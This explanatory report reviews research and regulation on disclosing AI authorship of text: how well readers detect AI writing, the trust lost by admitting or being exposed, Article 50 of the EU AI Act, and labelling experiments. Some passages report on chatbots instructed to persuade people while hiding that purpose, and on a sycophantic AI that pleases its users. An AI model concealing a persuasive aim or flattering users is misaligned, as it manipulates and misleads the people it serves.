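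The warning contained several pieces of information, so it is unclear which one mattered. People may have become wary because the chatbot was meant to persuade them, or because a campaign had instructed it to hide that purpose. The second is more damaging to admit, and a campaign whose chatbot disclosed its purpose would not have to admit it. Such a campaign might therefore lose less support than the participants' reactions suggest.

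## What happens when AI authorship is suspected, hidden or admitted?

Most text isn't labeled as human or AI writing, so readers who care who wrote it have to guess. They guess poorly, and when unsure they tend to assume a human wrote it. This assumption protects authors who don't disclose that they used AI. Authors who admit using AI usually lose some trust, but they seem to lose more if someone else exposes them.

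### How well do readers guess?

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested people who might be expected to do well because they knew about machine learning and had all used AI models. Thirty-three of them judged whether research paper abstracts were written by a human, by an AI, or by a human and then edited by an AI. They were right in 35 of 98 judgments (36%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They rarely thought an AI had done all the writing. Of the 33 judgments about fully AI-written abstracts, only three were correct, and 20 credited a human working alone.

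The participants' reasons show that the usual cues can mislead. One thought an AI-written abstract was the work of "a well educated researcher". Another blamed AI for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a human had written. A third couldn't decide whether a human abstract came from an AI or from someone who wasn't a native English speaker, which suggests that people writing in a second language may attract unfair suspicion. One participant correctly took the presence of numbers as a sign of a human author, but similar reasoning, though sensible, misled another, who took the lack of results in a human abstract as a sign of AI.

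Akpinar and colleagues also conclude that participants preferred abstracts they believed a human had written. The evidence is thin because participants attributed only ten abstracts entirely to AI. They rated those ten slightly higher for trust and clarity, but lower for engagement and conciseness, than the abstracts they attributed to humans. The AI abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, so the results may not hold for current models.

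More often, people write a draft and ask an AI to improve it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) studied this with 214 LinkedIn users. They took six posts from before 2020 and had two AI models revise them. Each participant rated one original and three revised posts, then reread them and judged whether a human had written each one without AI.

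| True source | Judged human | Judged AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 144 (67%) | 48 (22%) | 22 (10%) |
| Human, revised by AI | 275 (43%) | 276 (43%) | 91 (14%) |

Joos and colleagues report that people were right 49% of the time, which they describe as near chance. That probably understates people's ability. Three-quarters of the posts were AI-revised, so someone who always suspected AI would have scored 75%, and someone who never did would have scored 25%. Excluding "don't know" answers, people suspected AI in 50% of the revised posts and 25% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each kind, they would have been right about 63% of the time, which is better than guessing, although the figure for human posts rests on only six texts.

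Readers this skilled would still wrongly suspect many human posts where AI text is uncommon. If AI had revised 100 of every 1,000 posts (a made-up share), readers would, at the rates above, suspect 50 of the revised posts and 225 of the 900 human ones, so more than four in five of their suspicions would be wrong.

Telling an AI to hide its style did not make its writing harder to identify. Readers identified 45% of the revised posts as AI when the prompt was to make the post fit LinkedIn but "not sound like AI", and 41% when it was only to make the post fit LinkedIn. They also identified posts revised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often (49%) than posts revised by the much smaller Gemma 3 (37%), so a more capable model's writing isn't necessarily harder to spot.

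Some readers may be much better than others at identifying AI-written text. Dibia cites research in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) in which people who used AI models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Dibia also cites a study in which training raised people's accuracy to only about 55%. Akpinar's participants had also used AI models, but they read abstracts, which offer few clues because they are short and follow a standard form.

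### Suspicion when human and AI texts are mixed

Suspicion can lower trust even when no AI was involved. Joos and colleagues describe experiments by Jakesch and colleagues (2019) that used human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. People trusted hosts less when they believed the hosts had used AI, but only if they thought some profiles were written by AI and others by humans. Trust did not fall when they were told that AI had written all the profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

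One possible reason is that people compare hosts. Readers can't infer anything about one host from AI use that all hosts share, but if only some hosts use AI, readers may wonder why this one didn't bother to write a personal description. Most real websites have such a mix, and few tell readers which texts involved AI.

But readers must first wonder who wrote a text. Joos's participants rated the posts before anyone mentioned AI, and they found the revised posts about as trustworthy as the originals (a difference of 0.02 points on a 5-point scale, 95% CI −0.09 to 0.13). Participants who said afterwards that they had judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" tended to rate the revised posts lower than the originals. This is only a correlation, as was the finding about learners who disbelieved a human label on their feedback.

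Dibia looked for suspicions of AI authorship in 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored the reviews and flagged 38 (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, though two of these turned out to make no such claim. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category, including gardening and American history. However, the 35% represents only 13 flagged reviews of three books.

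Two of the reviewers were certainly wrong, because they accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean badly written. Shallow content was also a much more common complaint in flagged reviews than in other critical reviews (d = 0.90). Of the 36 real accusations, seven came with no evidence, and most of the rest were based mainly on style, shallowness or poor writing. Seven were based mainly on something more concrete, such as visible AI output or an author who didn't seem to exist. When several reviewers independently report this kind of evidence about the same book, their suspicion deserves more weight.

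Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt a book's position on the bestseller list. Books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others. But the sample included only bestsellers, so any book whose sales were ruined by suspicion would have been left out. The comparison therefore can't show that suspicion is harmless.

### What does it cost an author to admit using AI?

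*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 people. In each experiment, people trusted a person or firm less after learning that they had used AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less when the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages can't be converted into Cohen's d because they don't show how much trust varied between individuals.

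Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

These experiments compare admitting AI use with saying nothing about it, so they don't separate the effect of the admission from the effect of having used AI. People who hear nothing about AI may assume that a designer didn't use it. A designer who admits using it would then look worse than a silent colleague who may have used it just as much.

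Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because AI use seems less legitimate, meaning less proper and accepted in its setting. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three judgments: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the work, and whether the work authentically reflects the person's own judgment. In their experiment, disclosing AI use lowered all three. Their statistical model suggests that people first see AI use as unusual, then doubt the person's commitment and authenticity, and so trust the person less.

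The order of these steps is less certain than the fall in trust, because people who already distrust someone may also rate that person as less committed. The follow-up also includes written interviews about a personnel manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of 130 people, 76 had concerns, and their answers matched the three judgments. But the questions were leading. For example, Schilke and Reimann told participants that moral legitimacy meant doing the right thing and being sincere, then measured how much their answers concerned authenticity.

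If people object to AI use partly because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work. Concerns about effort and sincerity could last longer, especially for personal messages.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of disclosing AI authorship depends on the kind of text. They asked 261 people in Japan to read several texts and rate the supposed author of each. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, highlighted the supposedly affected sentences, and asked for the ratings again. The stated share ranged from 0% to 100% and was fictional, since GPT-4o had written every text.

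Impressions of the author worsened as the stated share increased. Nakano and colleagues add up the answers to several questions for each measure, so the table divides their estimates by the number of questions. The figures appear to apply when the stated share is about half and the reader has average knowledge of AI.

| Impression of the author (7-point scale) | Factual description | Personal message |
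|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Caring | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Likability | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Competence | −0.6 | −0.3 |

People who wrote personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, lost more trust and perceived warmth than people who wrote factual descriptions, but less credit for competence. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed only 10% of it. Participants who knew more about AI generally reacted less negatively.

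Asking participants for a second rating may have exaggerated the changes, as it may have for the students who rated the same feedback twice. Participants also learned about the AI from the researchers after forming an impression of the author, which is closer to exposure than to an author's own admission.

### Is exposure worse than admission?

Ober reports that Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user admitted it, but doesn't say how much further.

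In December 2024, for *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had been used to make them. Some participants saw a statement that AI had generated or edited the messages, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw no statement. A final group also saw no statement, but then read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for similar messages and choosing not to disclose it.

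The late revelation lowered trust in the CDC by 0.50 points more on a 7-point scale than early disclosure did, or about a third of a standard deviation. Long and colleagues found that early disclosure had no effect on trust in the CDC itself. This differs from Schilke and Reimann's results, perhaps because people already had firm opinions of the CDC and were judging an institution rather than one person's effort.

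Early disclosure did make the messages 0.18 points less credible, and "edited by AI" was no better than "generated by AI". Participants also answered fewer questions about the messages correctly. Long and colleagues say that people who saw the disclosure knew 17% less, but the result in their statistical model is 17% lower odds of a correct answer, which is a much smaller effect. Participants averaged about 79% correct, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer out of eight.

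In the late revelation, participants learned that the CDC had used AI, that it had decided to hide this, and that journalists had found out. An author who forgot to mention AI might lose less trust.

### When does staying silent pay?

A simple inequality describes the choice. Suppose an author has used AI and cares only about reputation. Let A be the reputation lost by admitting it, E the reputation lost if someone else reveals it, and p the chance of exposure. Silence then costs p × E on average, so the author should disclose when:

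A < p × E

Even if exposure damages trust much more than admission does, an author may do better to hide AI authorship when exposure is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author loses 10 points of trust by admitting it and 25 if exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, an author who says nothing loses only 2.5 points on average. Disclosure becomes the better choice only when the chance of exposure exceeds 10/25, or 40%.

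The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If readers doubled both penalties, authors would have no more reason to disclose AI use, but they would have more reason to avoid AI, because using it is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the smaller of A and p × E.

The risk of exposure grows as an author publishes more. If each of 20 texts has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure is 64%. With the same penalties, an author who stays silent would then lose an average of 16 points, assuming that the first exposure does all the damage. If a single admission could cover all 20 texts for a loss of 10 points, disclosing would be the better choice. A frequent writer who thinks that far ahead therefore has more reason to disclose than someone sending a single cover letter.

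Readers' guesses alone probably don't make p large, since they are unreliable and accusations are hard to prove. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can lead people to comply with disclosure rules if organisations enforce them strictly, for example with AI detectors. A legal duty to disclose could also add a fine to the consequences of exposure. But people falsely accused of using AI would suffer some of these consequences too. Organisations could instead reduce A by making AI use normal and accepted at work, which Schilke and Reimann also recommend.

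In the CDC experiment, early disclosure of AI authorship barely reduced trust in the agency, so even a small risk of exposure would justify disclosing to protect its reputation. An agency that cares mainly about whether people believe and remember its health advice might still prefer not to disclose.

The inequality also assumes that silence about AI use doesn't reduce credibility unless someone exposes that use. This may have been roughly true in Long's experiment, where messages that explicitly denied AI use were not reliably more credible than messages with no statement (p = 0.23). If readers come to suspect every unlabelled text, silence will reduce credibility more, including for authors who write everything themselves.

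### Where readers and writers disagree

Writers have a reason not to disclose AI use, and they also see less need for disclosure than readers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 Americans a short description of someone using AI to write a text, such as a job application, a tutorial or a story. They randomly assigned each participant to imagine being the reader or the writer, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the groups reflects the role people imagined rather than differences between actual readers and writers.

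Writers and readers disagreed strongly about disclosure when the writer gave the AI little guidance and let it take the lead. In Fang and colleagues' baseline situation, writers had 80% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. For example, if 80% of readers thought it necessary in such a case, about 45% of writers would agree.

When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI closely, readers were much less concerned about disclosure, and the gap between readers and writers almost disappeared, with writers' odds only about 5% lower. Fang and colleagues report that writers considered disclosure more necessary when they had steered the AI, but the estimated increase is only about as large as its standard error. It is therefore safer to conclude that steering mattered to readers and had no clear effect on writers. Readers and writers disagree most about texts in which the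 AI made most of the decisions.

The two groups did agree that disclosure was more necessary when the AI's words went into the final text with little change, and when the writer could not have produced a similar text alone. The writer's effort didn't reliably matter to either group, which is surprising because people often mention laziness when they explain why AI use lowers their opinion of an author. The purpose of the text didn't reliably matter either, although Nakano's results suggest that personal messages, which Fang and colleagues did not include, might have been an exception.

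Readers also disagree about whether authors should disclose AI use. Akpinar and colleagues sorted their 69 participants into three groups by their attitudes to AI. The largest group (39%) strongly supported disclosure in research and writing, and another 26% supported it more mildly. The remaining 35% were enthusiastic about AI and tended to disagree that authors should always disclose its use. One of them worried that disclosure could bias editors and reviewers.

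Even readers who want disclosure may penalise an author for providing it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed statements about how AI was used in a news story. Yet detailed statements lowered trust and subscription rates, while one-line statements did not. Both kinds led readers to check the story's sources more often, especially the detailed ones. Most who preferred a single line still wanted the option to see more detail.

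## What do disclosure rules require, and what can a label achieve?

Authors who expect to lose trust by admitting AI use have a reason to stay silent, but some governments now require disclosure by law. The European Union's rule, Article 50 of its AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under this rule, an AI-written article needs no visible label if the publisher has a competent person check it and takes responsibility for it.

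### What Article 50 requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe four duties. One concerns systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The other three affect text:

- Providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
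- Providers must also mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, so that software can detect where the material came from. This does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user supplied.
- Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system in their work, must visibly disclose that AI generated or altered certain published texts. They must do the same for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

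A machine-readable mark helps readers only if a browser, social network or other program checks for it and displays the result. Short texts are also hard to mark. Current watermarking methods work with basic reliability on texts of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, but often fail on anything shorter. The policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested were about 100 words long, so similar messages could easily circulate without a detectable watermark.

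The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That grace period, now over, never applied to chatbot notices or visible labels. Texts published before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, but AI texts written before that date and published later do.

Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

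The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until they were translated into all the EU's languages. Companies can sign the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code written by independent experts that adds no new duties. It offers practical instructions and an optional EU icon in three versions. Signing does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, but it can make compliance easier to show.

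### Which texts need a visible label?

The labelling duty applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Private letters, internal company documents and messages in small closed groups don't count. A text counts as informing the public only if it is meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts.

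The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and the environment, as well as economic, scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. An article on a lifestyle website about diets for a particular disease would qualify, and so would a weather service's storm warning on social media. A fantasy novel would not, nor would an advertisement, unless the advertisement made claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

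The rule therefore leaves out much of the writing for which researchers have measured label effects, including short stories, poems and advertisements for air fryers. It also leaves out feedback on a student's essay, because nobody publishes it.

A text that meets all these conditions still needs no visible label if it passes two further tests. First, a person with relevant knowledge must have examined its substance, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must have exercised real control over it. Either way, someone must have checked the facts. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and readers must be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them.

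Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough to qualify for the exception, and neither is a quick approval, a check by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies. The publisher also loses the exception if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

Suppose an AI model writes an article advising people with high blood pressure to eat less salt. The table shows how the rules would apply to the same words in three situations.

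| How the article reaches readers | Visible label on the text | Notice that they are dealing with an AI | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health website publishes it without review | Required | Not required | Required |
| The website publishes it after a named doctor checks the substance, and accepts editorial responsibility | Not required | Not required | Required on the AI's output, though editing may remove it |
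| A chatbot gives it to one user who asked | Not required | Required unless obvious | Required |

In the second case, the exception depends on how carefully the doctor reviewed the article. It would not apply if the doctor had only skimmed the article, even if it carried the doctor's name. But if the doctor checked every claim and found nothing to change, the website could publish the AI's exact words without a label.

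Other gaps depend on who publishes. Someone who posts the article on a purely personal, non-professional blog is not a deployer under the Act, and a social network that only hosts the post is not one either. However, the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

### Rules in China and California

China's rules cover more material. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China has required labels on all AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. The content must carry both a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata. There are penalties for removing labels and for labelling human work as AI-generated. The second penalty also matters for readers, who learn little from a label if people attach it to everything to be safe.

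Some US disclosure laws leave out text. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires clear disclosures for images, video and audio (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*).

Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 3030, does apply to written health messages and took effect in January 2025. As enacted, it requires clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when a message about their clinical information was written with generative AI, and to explain how to reach a human. A message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed needs no disclaimer. Like the EU, California lets organisations choose between telling people about the AI and having a qualified person check its work.

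### Does a label satisfy a wish to know?

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* argues that anyone designing a labelling scheme should first decide on its aim. One possible aim is to tell people how content was made.

People may have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading, whether or not the answer changes their beliefs. A vegetarian, for example, may want to know whether a sweet contains gelatine even if it tastes the same without it. If people have that right, experiments in which labels leave opinions unchanged are no argument against labels. For this purpose, a label works if people notice, understand and believe it.

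Labels can effectively tell readers that a text came from AI. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it. But readers easily miss an inconspicuous label, as many of Festor's participants seem to have done. The EU's guidelines therefore rule out disclosures hidden in menus or terms of use. A label achieves less when people already know they are dealing with AI. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label.

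The EU's exception for reviewed text is hard to reconcile with a right to know who wrote something. Fang and colleagues found that people thought disclosure more necessary when the AI's words went into the final text with little change. Yet if a doctor checks an AI-written article and approves every word, readers need not be told that AI wrote it. A supporter of the exception could reasonably reply that readers are mainly owed accurate information and a responsible publisher. But that reply defends a right to checked information rather than a right to know who wrote it.

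A right to know would also have drawbacks. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media, reports that Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Making disclosure mandatory therefore doesn't by itself protect honest authors from losing trust.

Mandatory disclosure makes the trust penalty for using AI fairer if people comply. Under a voluntary system, writers who disclose their AI use lose trust, while those who hide it keep theirs. A rule that everyone obeyed would remove that advantage. It might also shrink the penalty, since people in Jakesch's experiments did not trust Airbnb hosts less when they thought AI had written all the profiles. But if authorities rarely catch offenders, the penalty will still fall mostly on people who were willing to be honest.

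### Does a label help readers trust the right texts?

To improve readers' judgment, a label should make them more doubtful of false AI texts without making them doubt true ones. Existing labels don't seem to do this. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling the AI-generated image in a political post lowered belief in the post even when its claim was true.

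The reason may be that people treat a statement about how something was made as a statement about its accuracy. But an AI-generated illustration can accompany a correct news story, and an AI can write a correct article. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that a source label provides a category but no evidence about the item itself.

Whether it helps for a label to lower trust in all labelled texts equally depends on how many of them are wrong. If nine in ten are accurate, the label makes readers too doubtful of nine texts for every one they are right to question. The harm could also be greater for some texts than others. A weather service must label an AI-written storm warning that it issues without human review, and even a small loss of trust could matter if it stops people from taking shelter.

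This is the strongest practical objection to labelling all AI text, but the EU's exception for reviewed text partly answers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models write 1,000 health articles and 100 of them contain a serious error. Editors review 600 of the articles, including 60 of the bad ones, and correct four-fifths of those 60. That leaves serious errors in 12 of the 600 reviewed articles (2%), compared with 40 of the 400 unreviewed ones (10%).

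If only the unreviewed articles carry a label, the labeled articles have five times the error rate of the reviewed ones. If all 1,000 carried the same label, readers couldn't tell the two groups apart, and the labeled articles would have an error rate of 5.2%. Exempting reviewed text can therefore make an AI label a better guide to accuracy, even though it gives readers less information about authorship.

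But readers would have to know what the label meant. An EU label on an article implies that the publisher has not claimed the exception for human review, though a cautious publisher may label a reviewed article anyway. Readers can't learn this from the words "AI-generated". In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, people tended to assume that an AI had written the whole text, but the researchers did not ask whether participants thought an editor had checked it.

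### Does unlabelled text gain credit it hasn't earned?

Labelling some items may lead people to trust the unlabelled ones more. Researchers first studied this with fact-checkers' warnings and called it the "implied truth effect". If people see warnings on some false stories, they may assume fact-checkers have approved the stories without warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites evidence that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

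Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for a similar effect with AI labels in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

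Labels made AI images seem about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic, and seeing labels made unlabelled images seem about 0.05 standard deviations more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when only some items had labels.

A label helps when it makes people trust real photographs more, but the danger is that they may also come to trust unlabelled fakes.

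When half the AI images are labelled, the direct effect outweighs the spillover, and perceived authenticity falls by about 0.11 standard deviations on average across labelled and unlabelled AI images. If the spillover stayed at 0.05 standard deviations however many images were labelled, labelling more than one in six AI images would reduce overall belief in them. The spillover would probably be smaller if people rarely saw labels, so the break-even point could be lower.

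An average can still hide a serious problem. The unlabelled fakes may come from the people most determined to deceive, who have the least reason to obey a labelling law. These fakes could gain credibility because honest publishers use labels.

There is less reason to expect this with text, since Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. People may check an image for signs of fakery and take a missing label as reassurance, while a headline gives them other things to judge, such as whether the claim is plausible. But those experiments were run before Europeans had a legal reason to expect labels. Once people think the law requires a label on AI text, a missing label may influence them more, even though the law exempts reviewed articles, novels and personal blogs.

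### Can a label protect people from persuasion?

In the experiments on political messages, a plain AI label offered little protection against persuasion. Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour also have limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people using a sycophantic AI, one that tends to please its users. Participants saw either no label, a basic statement that the system was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a stronger warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

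The basic statement made no detectable difference. The two warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the AI. Compared with no label, the ordinary sycophancy warning reduced moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations, perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15. The stronger warning had similar effects. Neither warning did much to reduce the influence of the AI's advice.

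By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's persuasive effect by revealing its hidden instructions to change people's minds. Their participants may have resisted because they learned that someone was trying to manipulate them. A sycophantic AI usually encourages people in what they already think, so to heed a warning about it, they must doubt advice they are glad to hear, which may be harder.

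If this is right, a rule meant to protect people from manipulation should require chatbots to tell users who wants to persuade them, and of what. Article 50's chatbot notice discloses only that the chatbot is an AI system. Other laws, including those on political advertising and consumer protection, may require more.

### Does disclosure make anyone answerable?

A label shows readers that an AI wrote a text, but an AI can't publish a correction, pay compensation or lose a professional licence. To hold someone accountable, readers need to know which person or organisation is responsible for the text.

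Article 50 achieves this mainly through its exception, which lets a publisher leave out the label only if it accepts editorial responsibility and makes the responsible party easy to find. A publisher that uses the label doesn't have to do either, so a website can satisfy this part of the AI Act by labelling an article that nobody has read. It must still follow other laws, such as those on misleading advertising.

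The rule may still improve what gets published. If labels make readers trust publishers less, some publishers will pay for a proper human review to avoid the label. Articles would then be better checked, even if the label never improved any reader's judgment. The incentive would come from readers' penalty for AI text, although that penalty is unfair to accurate articles. No experiment described here tests whether publishers respond this way.

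Publishers might pretend to have reviewed an article. Signatories to the EU's code that lack editorial procedures should adopt a written policy and name someone responsible, but they don't have to record the review of each article. A regulator who suspects that an editor approved 200 articles in an afternoon may have trouble proving that nobody checked a particular one. Anyone with reason to believe that a publisher has broken the rule can complain to the authorities, but readers are poor at recognising AI text and can't see what happened in the newsroom.

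An honest review can fail too. In the experiment with deliberately wrong grades, teachers corrected less of the unfairness when they thought the overly harsh grades came from an AI rather than a colleague. Reviewers of AI articles might defer in the same way. The guidelines reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to have relevant knowledge and check facts, but they can't ensure that reviewers are sceptical.

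### "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted"?

A publisher who labels a text has to choose the wording. Many authors would prefer "AI-assisted" to "AI-generated" because it sounds milder, but it doesn't seem to protect them much, and readers disagree about what it means.

*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,641 Americans read news, travel descriptions, health posts or jokes. People had written all the texts. Each participant read three texts, labelled at random as "By" a named person, by a named person "with AI assistance", or "AI-generated". The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

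| Rating | Human | Human with AI assistance | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Creator's qualifications | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Effort put into the text | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

Both AI labels slightly lowered satisfaction and perceived qualifications, and the two labels did not differ significantly on either measure. The labels had no significant effect on how trustworthy or original people found the text. The fall in satisfaction fits Raj and colleagues' finding that a story lost as much appeal when the label credited a person working with AI as when it credited AI alone.

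The researchers also asked people what the labels meant. For "with AI assistance", 144 people said that a human supplied an idea or outline and an AI wrote the text, while 111 said that a human wrote a draft and an AI corrected it. Another 74 thought the AI had found or checked the facts and the human had written the text. The same label could therefore describe a text in which an AI wrote every sentence or one in which it only corrected the punctuation.

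Among comments that mentioned accuracy, about 74% of the 57 about AI assistance described it as making content less accurate, while 80% of the 40 about AI-generated content described that content as more accurate. Some participants reasoned that computers are good with facts and don't lie. These comments show that a label can suggest the opposite of what its designers intended. But they came from a small minority who chose to raise the subject, so we can't tell from them what most readers think.

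An early draft of the EU's code used the categories "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content*. The final version has one icon for "AI generated" content, another for "AI modified" content and a third with only "AI". The law firm Philip Lee explains that "modified" is for existing human work that someone has partly changed with AI. That is clearer than "assisted", because it at least means that a human version came first. In user tests of the EU icon in several member states, designs with an explicit word such as "modified" were also easier to notice and understand.

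But "modified" still covers a wide range of changes. Joos and colleagues argue that labels should distinguish grammar correction from full generation, and AI edits that add content from those that only change the style. New content can make a post seem more credible even though nobody has verified it. A percentage such as "30% AI" would not solve the problem. Readers told that a given share of the text "was generated or edited by AI", the wording Nakano and colleagues used, can't know whether the AI corrected the spelling in those sentences or invented the facts.

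### Statements of human review

Evidence is mixed on whether readers accept AI text more readily when the label says that a person checked it. In Altay and Gilardi's study, a journalist's involvement seemed to reassure people reading headlines, but in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, a doctor's revisions did little to make readers more accepting of AI medical advice.

The journalist was in charge from the start, while the doctor came in only at the end. Readers may care more about who made the main decisions than about who did the final check. The subjects and measures also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

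The reason given for using AI can also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. People responded better when the news organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. The organisation still lost trust compared with using a photograph. An explanation that helps readers understand the choice may soften the penalty. But more information is not always better for the publisher, since the detailed statements in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* lowered trust in a news story.

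### Labels that warn of harm

A label can also warn that content may be misleading, instead of only describing how it was made. Wittenberg and colleagues compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The table shows how much each label reduced belief in the post's main claims compared with no label.

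| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| Generated using AI | Second | about −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | Second | about −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | Second | about −0.21 |
| Generated using AI and could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |
| Edited or digitally altered and could mislead people | Second | −0.28 |

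(The approximate figures follow from the average effects and interactions in the published analysis.)

In the second experiment, warning people that an image could mislead them worked about as well as telling them that AI had generated it. Combining the two had a larger effect than either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that the two statements partly convey the same message, because people who read "AI-generated" already suspect that the image is misleading.

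Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with a post. This is a weakness if the labels are meant to slow the spread of falsehoods. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest it could be an advantage if the labels are meant only to inform, since most AI content is not harmful and there is no reason to discourage people from sharing it.

These results may not apply to text, because they come from images, which people may treat as evidence that an event took place. The experiments also used only misleading posts, so any fall in belief counted as a success, and the results can't show how much a warning would reduce belief in an accurate post.

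In Altay and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, a "false" label had a much stronger effect than an AI label, and it didn't penalise true stories because it appeared only on false ones. Altay and Gilardi recommend explicitly marking harmful AI content, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Someone must first establish, however, that a claim is false or misleading. An honest publisher can report using AI without making that judgment, and a platform can often detect a machine-readable mark automatically, but neither step shows whether the text is true.
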